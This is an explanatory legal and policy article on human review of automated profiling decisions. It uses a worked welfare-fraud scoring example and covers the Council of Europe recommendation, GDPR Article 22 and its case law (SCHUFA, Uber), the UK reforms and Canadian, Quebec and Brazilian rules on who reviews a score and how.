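# Human review of high-risk profiling decisions: the reviewer's competence, the explanation owed, and whether review works

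## What is high-risk profiling, and why should a person review its results?

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person: whether she will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall ill or cheat on a benefit claim. Banks, insurers, employers, tax offices and welfare agencies use it to sort far more people than their staff could examine one by one. The definition in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8* (2021) runs from work performance and economic situation to health, reliability and movements, and it includes machine learning. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union.)

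Profiling counts as high-risk when it has legal or other significant effects on people, uses sensitive data, targets vulnerable people or reaches a very large number of people. Lawmakers and regulators often want human review of such systems, meaning that a person looks at the result and can change it. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for the decision. Lawyers call the person whose data it uses the *data subject*, which means the same as "the person affected".

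### From data to a score, and from a score to an action

Most modern profiling systems learn from past cases. The computer scientist Benoît Frenay and the lawyer Yves Poullet explain the mechanism with house prices in the Council of Europe's *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), the expert study behind the recommendation. (Its document number dates from 2019, its final version from October 2020.) An estate agency has records of the homes it has sold and wants to predict what the next one will fetch. It writes the price as a weighted sum:

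price = (a × surface area) + (b × bedrooms) + (c × nearby shops) + (d × noise pollution) + (e × age)

The weights a to e are unknown at first. In the training phase, a computer searches for the values that bring the formula closest to the prices of homes already sold. The formula with those weights is the *model*. In the prediction phase, the agency enters the details of a home that has just come onto the market and gets an estimate. Few models are this easy to read. Frenay and Poullet also show a neural network with 23,885,392 parameters.

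The same procedure can predict fraud by a benefit claimant instead of the price of a home. The result is a *risk score*, a number that the system assigns to a person. The score has no effect until the controller sets a *threshold* for acting on it. If a person's score is above the threshold, the bank refuses the loan, for example, or the tax office opens an investigation.

Take an invented case. A welfare office runs a fraud-risk model on its claimants, and payments stop for anyone who scores above 0.75. One claimant scores 0.81. Every claimant starts from a base of 0.30. Hers rises by 0.19 for a mismatch in her income records, by 0.22 for three recent addresses and by 0.10 for a shared bank account:

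0.30 + 0.19 + 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.81

The mismatch has an innocent cause, which is that her employer sent in its report late. Without those 0.19 points she would have scored 0.62 and her payments would have continued. (A statement of that form, which names a change in the person's data that would have changed the result, is a *counterfactual explanation*.)

Scores of 0.74 and 0.76 indicate almost the same risk, but the person with the higher score loses their income. Somebody at the office had to pick the threshold of 0.75. It could not be chosen from the data alone, because a lower threshold catches more fraud but also cuts off more honest people. How many honest people the office may cut off to catch one more fraudster is a policy question.

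### Why a sound score can be wrong about one person

Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, so that of every hundred claimants who score 0.81, eighty-one have committed fraud. The score is accurate for the group, but the office stops payments to all hundred, including the nineteen who have not committed fraud, and no one can tell from the score who those nineteen are. Frenay and Poullet make the same point with a stronger profile. Once a model shows that 95% of the people who share someone's profile are, say, con men, it becomes hard to deny that this person is one too. Yet if 2,000 people share the profile, a hundred of them are innocent.

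The house-price formula has the same weakness, but it hardly matters there. A linear model is too simple to explain market prices perfectly, as the Council of Europe study acknowledges, but it is probably accurate enough for the agency's needs. The agency prices many homes and can tolerate small errors in either direction. A mistake about a claimant's benefit, however, harms her even if the office decides other people's claims correctly.

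Some errors come from what the data leave out. Frenay and Poullet imagine a recruitment system that excludes every graduate who took more than five years to finish a master's degree. It would reject a candidate who needed seven because of ill health. The rule may well pick out weaker candidates on average, but the data don't include the illness. The claimant's case is similar. Income mismatches may be correlated with fraud, in which case 0.19 is a reasonable weight, but the formula has no term for an employer who reports late. A reviewer can find that out in five minutes by phoning the employer.

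This is the most practical argument for human review, but it holds only when the reviewer brings in facts that the model did not have. If she only rereads the same three risk factors, she has no better way than the model to distinguish the nineteen from the eighty-one, and may well do worse.

Another argument for human review does not depend on accuracy. Frenay and Poullet hold that a decision made without giving the individual a chance to be heard, and sometimes without a chance to understand the reasons, may in some cases violate human dignity because it reduces a person to the subject of a calculation. They acknowledge the usual complaints about managers who hire or promote by instinct (subjectivity, a bad mood, too little information) and grant that a system which treats all candidates alike has obvious attractions. They reply that other people can contradict a human judgement and get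 it revised, whereas a computed result is presumed to be true. This reply supports review only where somebody is willing to contradict the computer.

### Before the decision, or on request

A person can review the system's output at two points. In *review before the decision*, a person considers the output before it takes effect. For example, an officer sees the 0.81, looks into the file and decides whether to stop the payments. In *review on request*, the system has already decided, and a person re-examines the case because the affected person asks. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe one of the simplest versions of this, in which software decides on a customer's insurance application and she can telephone the company to ask a human to reconsider. In both cases, the person who re-examines the output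 is the *reviewer*, and a reviewer's decision to depart from it is an *override*.

Review before the decision could spare the claimant any interruption in payments and protect people who would never think of complaining. But the officer doing that review works from the file, which shows a mismatch. Review on request starts after the payments have stopped, and only if the claimant asks for it, but she can then supply the fact that settles the case.

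*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two forms of review before a decision by what happens if the human does nothing. The person is a "gate" if the system needs her approval to go ahead, and a "switch" if it goes ahead unless she vetoes the result in time. When an officer is overworked, cases pile up at a gate, whereas a switch lets the system stop payments that nobody has looked at.

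On this account, a compulsory sign-off is still a gate even when it has become routine, so a human can be causally necessary to every decision without examining any of them. Approving the output without examining the case is *rubber-stamping*. A *solely automated decision* is one in which no human took a meaningful part, so a rubber-stamped decision still counts as solely automated. Baum and Laux say explicitly that, besides the right causal position, the human needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

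Even diligent reviewers can rubber-stamp results because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to stop checking, when other evidence points against it. Frenay and Poullet don't use the term, but they describe a pressure that would strengthen this bias. Because people credit the computer with objectivity, an official who departs from its suggestion risks looking mistaken or unacceptably subjective, while one who follows a bad suggestion does not.

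### From the French law of 1978 to the Council of Europe

Concern about automated profiling predates today's technology. France addressed it in its data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of the bill, in a text of the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, barred courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. A companion rule, in an earlier Sénat text of the same bill, gave officials and private firms more room. They could use automated processing for such decisions, but not as the *sole* basis ("seul fondement"). The word "sole" has caused trouble ever since, because a controller can add a human signature and say that the processing was not the sole basis.

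The European Union took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Hoofnagle and colleagues trace that article to French law. In a bill it later put before the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the French government claimed that France had largely inspired the whole Directive. Article 15 remained a "dead letter", a phrase Hoofnagle and colleagues repeat, but its wording was carried over into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's present law.

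The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, dates from 1981, and its first recommendation on profiling from 2010. Frenay and Poullet wrote their study to assess what had changed since 2010, chiefly the arrival of machine learning. In November 2021 a new recommendation replaced the old one. One aim was to bring the text into line with the modernised treaty, Convention 108+, according to the Council of Europe's announcement, *Profiling should not harm human rights nor democratic societies* (2021).

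The study has no official standing because it gives only Frenay and Poullet's own opinions, but it is blunter about human review than the text that followed. Where companies profile customers or staff, they write, a right to challenge the result is effective only if the company sets up a competent unit with enough expertise to question the "truth" that comes out of the computer. For public authorities, they want a genuine supervisory procedure for decisions that a profiling system proposes, and a real opportunity for those affected to express their views. To test whether a decision is purely automated, they ask whether the responsible human has a genuine capacity, "in terms of time and competence", to deviate from the computer's proposal, and whether she ever does.

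### What the 2021 recommendation contains

The Council of Europe names four kinds of high-risk profiling, as examples rather than a closed list:

- profiling that has legal effects or a significant impact on the person, or on the group of people it identifies;
- profiling that, because of its audience, context or purpose, risks unduly influencing people, especially where the controller knows far more than they do, and above all children and other vulnerable people;
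- profiling that uses special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, or that aims to detect or predict them;
- profiling that affects a very large number of people, including profiling by online platforms.

The claimant's case belongs under the first heading, since losing a welfare benefit is a standard example of a legal effect. The words "detect or predict" under the third heading address a complaint Frenay and Poullet had made that EU law focused too much on whether the data were sensitive and too little on what the controller was doing with them. For example, surnames are not sensitive data, but searching for all those that end in "ski" is a search for people of Polish origin.

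Some duties depend on whether profiling is classed as high-risk. If a controller relies on consent for high-risk profiling, that consent should be explicit, and the Council of Europe wants small firms to be as strict as large ones. Principles 5.5 to 5.8 cover review, and most of them also apply to profiling that is not high-risk.

Principle 5.5 descends from the French rule. Under it, a person should be able to object to a decision that has legal effects or significantly affects her, if the controller based it solely on profiling. There are exceptions, subject to safeguards, for decisions that the law provides for or that a contract requires. These exceptions are wide enough that the right to object may be missing just where people would most want it, since a welfare office normally acts under a statute and a lender often under a contract.

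Principle 5.6 applies whenever a profiling system issues a decision or a draft decision. It does not depend on the word "sole", so it still applies when a clerk signs the decision. The Council of Europe "strongly" recommends that the controller consider all the particularities of the data and not simply rely on results taken out of context. In high-risk cases, the controller should also inform the person of the algorithmic operations and their consequences for her. The human reviewer appointed by the controller must be able, "on the basis of reasonable arguments", to decide not to rely on the system's recommendation. The clause requires the reviewer to have arguments for departing from the score but not for following it, so it does little to relieve the pressure that Frenay and Poullet had described.

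Under principle 5.7, people affected by a decision based on profiling should have a right to a meaningful explanation that lets them understand the justification for the decision. A controller may withhold information to protect trade secrets or intellectual property only where disclosure would seriously affect those rights, and the person must still be able to understand the decision. States may restrict the right to an explanation by law, for reasons such as public safety. Fraud detection is an obvious candidate for such a restriction, and even Frenay and Poullet accept that publishing the criteria for catching benefit fraud would defeat their purpose.

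Principle 5.8 provides for review on request. The person affected should have the right to challenge the profiling before a reviewer whom the controller nominates, who has access to all the information about the profiling and how it works, and who is "qualified to modify or delete the decision". The person can also go to the regulator and the courts. Compared with the study, this gives the reviewer more authority but perhaps less expertise. One nominated person replaces the competent unit that could question the computer, and "qualified" can be read as meaning only that the reviewer has the power to change the result. The reviewer also works for the organisation that made the decision.

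Principle 5.8 would give the claimant an officer who can see where the 0.19 came from, hear about the late report and restart the payments. The Council of Europe recommends that governments take the principles into account in their law and practice, but the recommendation is not binding, so she could not insist on a review by citing it. Any right to a human reviewer that she can enforce has to come from legislation.

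## When does the law require human review?

In the European Union, the claimant would rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers banks and employers as well as public offices. Several later laws either borrow its wording or were drafted to avoid its problems.

### The general rule and its exceptions

Paragraph 1 gives a person the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, whether or not it involves profiling, if it has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the highest court on EU law, first ruled on the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that, despite the word "right", paragraph 1 is a prohibition in principle, which a controller can break even if nobody has objected. A welfare office therefore needs a legal ground before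 it lets software stop any payments.

Paragraph 2 supplies three possible grounds:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Even then, paragraph 4 allows a controller to base such a decision on sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, the controller must have suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but does not bind by itself, adds that these decisions should not concern children. It also gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise, and the welfare office would probably use that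 ground.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A controller that has none of the three grounds can still use the software, provided a human takes a meaningful part in each decision. In effect, the controller chooses between human review on request and human review in every decision, and its choice determines what the person can demand afterwards.

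Paragraph 3 does not mention decisions authorised by statute, such as the claimant's. The article leaves her protection to whatever the national legislature thinks suitable. The CJEU has held that the national law must include at least the rights in paragraph 3: human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to challenge the result. This closes most of the gap, but Article 23 of the GDPR still lets states restrict these rights by law for purposes that include taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

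A separate rule, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police profiling. It has no exceptions for contract or consent. Police may make a solely automated decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, or significantly affects them, only if a law authorises it and gives that person at least the right to human intervention.

### What "similarly significantly" and "solely" mean

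Losing a benefit is a legal effect, because it changes what the state owes the claimant. Being refused a loan doesn't change a person's legal rights, since no one has a right to a loan, but it may affect her just as badly. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of such similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018, the relevant factors are whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes her or discriminates against her. Most targeted advertising would not meet this standard.

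The word "solely" is harder to interpret. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes it as a long-standing concern. Like "sole" in the French law, it can be read to mean that any human signature takes a decision outside the article. The 2018 guidelines reject this reading, require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and warn controllers against fabricating it. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a controller that wants to save money has good reason to challenge them.

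Suppose the welfare office stops payments to 10,000 people a year. An officer who spends thirty seconds on each case, long enough to open it and click "approve", needs about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Spending half an hour on each case would take 5,000 hours, roughly the working year of three officers. If the office can pass off the thirty-second review as human involvement, it avoids the prohibition, the safeguards that come with the exceptions, and the GDPR's special duties to inform people about the logic of automated decisions.

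The claimant is then worse off than if the software had acted alone, because in that case she could have demanded a reviewer and told him about her employer's late report. The office can now reply that a human has already decided her case, even though the officer's role was nominal.

### When the score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness for lenders. After it sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase the data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

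This defence would have left OQ with nobody to ask about her score. SCHUFA had calculated it but denied making any decision, and the lender that made the decision generally would not know how the score was calculated. After the Hessian data protection authority rejected her complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

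The CJEU split Article 22(1) into three conditions and found all of them met. A "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was undisputedly automated profiling. The effect on OQ was significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan in almost all cases. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

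The judges asked how much the score mattered to the bank's decision. They did not examine what the bank's staff did with the file, or whether their part was meaningful. Because the score determined the outcome "in almost all cases", later approval by a person at the bank did not take it outside Article 22. This makes a nominal human reviewer much less useful for avoiding Article 22, at least where one company produces the score and another acts on it.

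How much reliance counts as drawing strongly is unclear. The court set no percentage, and a percentage alone would prove little. If a lender refuses ninety-eight of every hundred people with low scores, its staff may be following the score without real review, or they may have read all the files and found good reason to depart from the score twice. The remedy is also awkward, because if SCHUFA makes the decision, SCHUFA has to provide the human intervention. Its staff can correct the data and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan.

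The CJEU did not declare credit scoring illegal, but SCHUFA needed one of the three grounds to do it. The most likely was a German statute on scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the statute because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left the German judges to decide whether the statute sufficed. It added that a national law cannot authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles, or settle in advance, for every case, whether the company's interests outweigh the person's.

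In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to the public employment service, which had planned to sort jobseekers by their computed chances of finding work and leave the final decision to its counsellors. The court held that the counsellors' final say was not enough to decide the case, and sent it back for findings on how far the computed result would determine their decisions. This weakens an argument that a welfare office running its own model could make, that the ruling does not concern it because it holds both the score and the decision, and so claimants do not lose protection through a split between two companies.

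### Symbolic humans at Uber

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal directly addressed nominal human involvement on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that the drivers lost a significant part of their income and had no personal contact with the company beforehand. They asked Uber for information about the automated decision. Uber replied that the decision was not automated, because members of its risk team had investigated and two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

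The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, on the facts before it, human review at Uber was only a symbolic act, as the EU agency Eurofound reports in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The law firm BDK Advokati concludes in *Uber judgment* that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Having a second person sign off does not improve the review if neither person has looked into the case.

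Two related judgments on the same day widened the range of decisions that count as automated. One dealt with how Uber matches drivers to passengers, sets prices and calculates ratings. The other, which WageIndicator also summarises, concerned the ride-hailing company Ola and included its "fraud probability score". The court treated several of these processes, including the fraud score, as automated decisions. A Dutch court therefore accepted that a score could be a decision before the CJEU did.

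The drivers had sued for information, and three of the four in the deactivation case won it, but the court did not order Uber to have a competent person reconsider the deactivations. Uber was slow to provide even the information, and in October 2023 the drivers had to go back to court over its failure to comply.

Under both lines of case law, the claimant has trouble getting evidence. She can't see how long the officer spent on her file or how often officers depart from the score, because the office holds those records. A court can draw conclusions if the office fails to produce them, as happened to Uber, but only after someone sues.

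### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. Parliament later replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new articles have been in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

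A British company no longer has to rely on a contract, a statute or explicit consent to let software take a significant decision about someone. An ordinary lawful basis for using the data is usually enough. The company must instead give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply whatever the legal basis, including to decisions under a statute, which Article 22(3) does not cover.

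The old structure still applies to sensitive data. If the welfare office's model used the claimant's health records, the office could make a solely automated decision only with her explicit consent, or where a law or contract called for the decision and a substantial public interest justified using the data. A controller also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests" to automate significant decisions. This new British category covers purposes such as preventing crime, for which the controller need not weigh its own interests against the person's.

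The British text is clearer than the European one about nominal human review. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. An organisation whose reviewer spends thirty seconds on each decision would struggle to show meaningful involvement. But Article 22D lets the responsible minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. A future government could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping or to accept a quick sign-off as sufficient.

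The Act also has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services, and they treat human review quite differently:

- The police need not tell a suspect about an automated decision, or hear her, if doing so would harm an investigation or public security, for example. In that case they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is compulsory review that she never asked for and may never hear about.
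- For the intelligence services, the restriction covers only "entirely automated" decisions, in which no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. An opportunity that nobody uses is enough to escape it. Baum and Laux's "switch", where the system goes ahead unless someone stops it, would take every decision outside the rule.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

For a lender, the difference between British and EU law depends largely on what "necessary" means. EU law already allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, but a bank can nearly always ask an employee to read the application instead, which on a strict reading makes automation unnecessary. The 2018 guidelines are slightly less strict and accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software for the first selection. A bank with a few hundred applications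 a day cannot be sure whether its automated decisions count as necessary.

The European Commission tried to settle this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it proposed on 19 November 2025. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may take them. The list kept the three existing grounds, but the contract ground would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The right to human intervention in paragraph 3 would have remained, so the proposal would mainly have weakened review before the decision, which more lenders could have replaced with review on request.

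The EU's data protection authorities said in February 2026 that the proposed changes to Article 22 needed clarification to be meaningful and legally sound, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. Later that month, the Council of the EU (where the member states' governments negotiate, not the Council of Europe) circulated its first compromise draft. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of these changes.

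The changes to Article 22 came back within two months, in a weaker form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, presented a second draft that reinstated an amendment to the article but kept the prohibition, the wording of the right and the three exceptions. The concession to business moved to recital 38 in the preamble, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. A recital has less force than an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, such as "necessary" here. Under that draft, lenders would get much of what the Commission had offered them.

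The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two summaries, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times) and *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law), do not mention Article 22 among the main changes. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. The present Article 22 and the case law on it continue to apply until the two institutions adopt a text.

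### The AI Act and other EU rules without "solely"

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and requires organisations that use the systems to assign someone to do so. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions to grant, reduce or revoke essential public benefits, so the welfare office's model would probably qualify. These duties apply whether or not an officer takes the final decision.

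These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. It adopted the AI part of the omnibus package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include all those just mentioned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Digital Watch attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards, official guidance and the appointment of national authorities (*Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*).

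Even when the AI Act's oversight duties apply, the claimant cannot use them to demand a reviewer. The Act requires somebody to monitor the system and be able to intervene or stop it. In most cases that person does not have to look at each decision, and could do the job properly without opening the claimant's file.

Some narrower EU laws provide stronger rights to human involvement. The new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness check *involves* automated processing. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a driver in the same position as those in Amsterdam would no longer have to show that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Neither directive covers decisions about welfare benefits.

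### Canada, Quebec and Brazil

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It applies to systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so adding a human does not take a system out of its scope. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns an impact level from I to IV, according to how seriously the decisions could affect people and how easily the effects could be reversed. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

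The directive requires review before the decision more clearly than any of the other laws here, and nobody has to ask for the review. But each department answers the questionnaire about its own system, and it has an incentive to score the system low because a higher level means more work. The human who must make the final decision can still spend only thirty seconds on it. The directive is also an internal government policy that binds departments but is not a statute, so a person denied a human decision-maker would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

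Quebec chose review on request. Section 12.1 of its private-sector privacy act, in force since September 2023, applies to any decision based *exclusively* on automated processing of personal information. The effect on the person need not be significant, so the dispute over the meaning of "similarly significantly" does not arise. The business needs no special ground for making such a decision, but it must tell the person that the decision was automated, no later than when it informs her of the result. It must then give her the opportunity to submit observations to a member of staff who is "in a position to review the decision". The section does not expressly oblige that employee to reconsider the decision. Since "exclusively" raises the same problem as "solely", a business could avoid the section altogether by giving a human a nominal role.

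Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally gave people a right to have a natural person review solely automated decisions that affected their interests. The president removed the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure that December, before the law had taken effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but the next president vetoed it, saying it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Article 20 still gives people a right to a review, but it does not prevent the controller from having software carry it out.

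An automated review can correct an error in one of the formula's data fields. If the welfare office reran the formula on the same data, the claimant would score 0.81 again. But if she could first have her income record corrected, her score would fall to 0.62 and her payments would resume. An automated review cannot take account of a circumstance for which the formula has no term, and the objection from human dignity still applies.

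| Law | Trigger | When review takes place | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | On request if an exception permits the decision; otherwise a human must take a meaningful part beforehand | Binding on public and private controllers |
| EU AI Act | High-risk use of AI, even if a human takes the final decision | Oversight while the system is in use; no general right to have one's own case reviewed | Binding; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
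| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request; beforehand if the decision uses sensitive data and no exception applies | Binding since 5 February 2026; ministers can adjust key definitions with Parliament's approval |
| Canada, federal directive | Federal decision that a system makes or assists, at impact level III or IV | Before the decision, without a request | Binding on federal departments as internal policy, not as statute |
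| Quebec, section 12.1 | Decision based exclusively on automated processing, whatever its effect | After the decision, when the person submits observations | Binding on private businesses since September 2023 |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | On request, but the reviewer need not be human | Binding on public and private controllers |

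## What must the reviewer know and be able to do?

Article 22 of the GDPR requires human intervention but does not specify what the reviewer must know, which papers he must see or how long he should spend on them. The articles that replaced it in the UK are hardly more specific, so regulators have written most of the detail.

The fullest account of review on request is *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The draft is dated 31 March 2026, and the ICO (2026) consulted on it until 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to issue final guidance that summer, and a statutory code of practice was unlikely to take effect before 2027.

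The most detailed text on review before the decision is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put out for consultation in March 2025. It published the final guidance that July. The authority did not write the document for review on request, but considers the same points relevant to it.

### The claimant's case, step by step

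Suppose the law sets an income limit of €1,400 a month for the claimant's benefit, and lets the office stop payments only if she earned more than that or deliberately concealed income. She declared wages of €1,150 for March and €1,150 for April. Her employer sent the March report a month late, so the office's database shows nothing for March and €2,300 for April. The model detected a mismatch, her score reached 0.81 and her payments stopped. She now asks for a human to review the case.

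The reviewer first collects the model's inputs and the facts behind them. The inputs are three entries (income mismatch, three recent addresses, shared bank account) and their weights. The facts are in her payslips, the employer's reports, the address register and the bank records. The ICO expects controllers to give the reviewer access to "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used. The records do differ, so the "mismatch" entry is true, and a reviewer who compared the database figure of €2,300 with the income limit would conclude that the model was right. Only the payslips and the date on the late report show what happened. To look for them, he has to know how wages get into the database and who holds the original documents.

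He also has to hear the claimant. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer considers any evidence she supplies as well as the data the system used. He should ask about all three risk factors, even if she has complained about only one, because she may not know that the others counted against her. She tells him that her employer's payroll office was behind, that she shares the account with her mother, and that she moved twice to get away from a violent partner. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives a similar example: an algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. It also warns that people may resent further questions, and that special rules limit the use of sensitive data. The reviewer therefore needs tact and a sense of which questions he can leave out.

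Her account isn't proof, so the reviewer checks it with her employer, who confirms that the April entry contains two months' wages. He then moves €1,150 back to March. If he only put a note in her file, the model would flag her again on its next run. Reviewers can't always make such a correction. In another of the Dutch examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told her how to change anything in the system.

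Next, the reviewer has to judge what the score can show. Even a perfectly calibrated score describes a group, and the claimant is no longer a typical member of that group once he knows why her records differed. Nobody has counted how many people with an explained mismatch turn out to have committed fraud. The score was a reason to open her file, but it adds little to what he has found in it.

Few real models are perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer needs some statistics to make sense of the error rates that a supplier gives him. Suppose another office buys a model that is "95% accurate", in the sense that it flags 95% of fraudsters and leaves 95% of honest claimants alone. The office has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are fraudsters. The model flags 190 of the fraudsters, but it also flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claimants, which is 490 people. The share of honest people among those it flags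 is

490 / (190 + 490) = 72%

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens lists basic knowledge of statistics among the things a controller should ask about. A reviewer who took "95% accurate" to mean that 95% of the people on his list were guilty would start nearly every case with the wrong expectation. The authority also suggests testing whether reviewers know which inputs matter most, how the output changes when an input changes, how often the algorithm makes mistakes and when its output is likely to be wrong. With the claimant's model, a reviewer can work out the effect of an input by subtraction. With a large neural network, the reviewer would need special software or a colleague who understood it.

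Discrimination is harder to find in a single file. Suppose the office flags 8% of honest claimants born abroad and 2% of those born in the country. The reviewer sees only files the model has flagged, one at a time, so he can't calculate either percentage. He can notice and report that the 0.22 for three recent addresses penalises people who flee violence at home, most of whom are women. The office has to look for other discrimination by comparing groups. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that organisations should investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination before they use automated risk selection, and reassess it periodically.

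The reviewer then applies the legal test to the claimant. She earned €1,150 in each month, which is under the limit of €1,400, and she declared all of it, so neither ground for stopping the payments exists. The score is irrelevant because a high score is not one of the grounds. In a less clear case, he would also need to know the exceptions, such as a hardship clause, and how much discretion the law gives him. Respondents to the Dutch consultation said that human insight protects dignity but can also make exceptions to the rule possible (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025).

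The reviewer can now decide afresh by asking whether he would stop the recipient's payments on this evidence if nobody had done so yet. Asking instead whether she has given him enough reason to overturn the computer's decision would put the burden of proof on her. He restarts the payments and orders the arrears paid.

Finally, he records his reasons: what he examined, what she told him, what he corrected and why the legal grounds were missing. The ICO wants controllers to record how the human reviewed the decision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch authority, wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it, which is fairer than the Council of Europe's principle 5.6. An organisation without such records may be unable to defend reviews it did carry out. The Dutch authority told the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, that meaningful human intervention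 did not always follow a selection by its systems, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

### Why correcting an input and rerunning the model is not enough

The office could have avoided most of this work by correcting the April entry and running the model again. The claimant would have scored 0.62 and correctly got her money back, but nobody would have reviewed her case.

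Suppose the office had set its threshold at 0.60 instead of 0.75. The same correction would bring her score down to 0.62, but her payments would stay stopped, even though her wages were under the limit and she had declared them. The rerun's result differs only because the office chose a different threshold.

Further corrections could not clear her either. If the office also removed the points for the addresses and the shared account, her score would fall to the base of 0.30, the lowest possible on this model. The office would still be attributing a 30% risk of fraud to a woman whose innocence it had established. A rerun can also miss real fraud. A claimant with tidy records and €3,000 a month in undeclared cash wages would pass easily.

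Even the figure of 0.62 is uncertain. The model learned the weight of 0.19 from all past mismatches, both innocent and guilty. Removing that weight treats the claimant as if she had never had a mismatch. This is a sensible approximation, but the office has no data on people whose mismatch it has investigated and explained.

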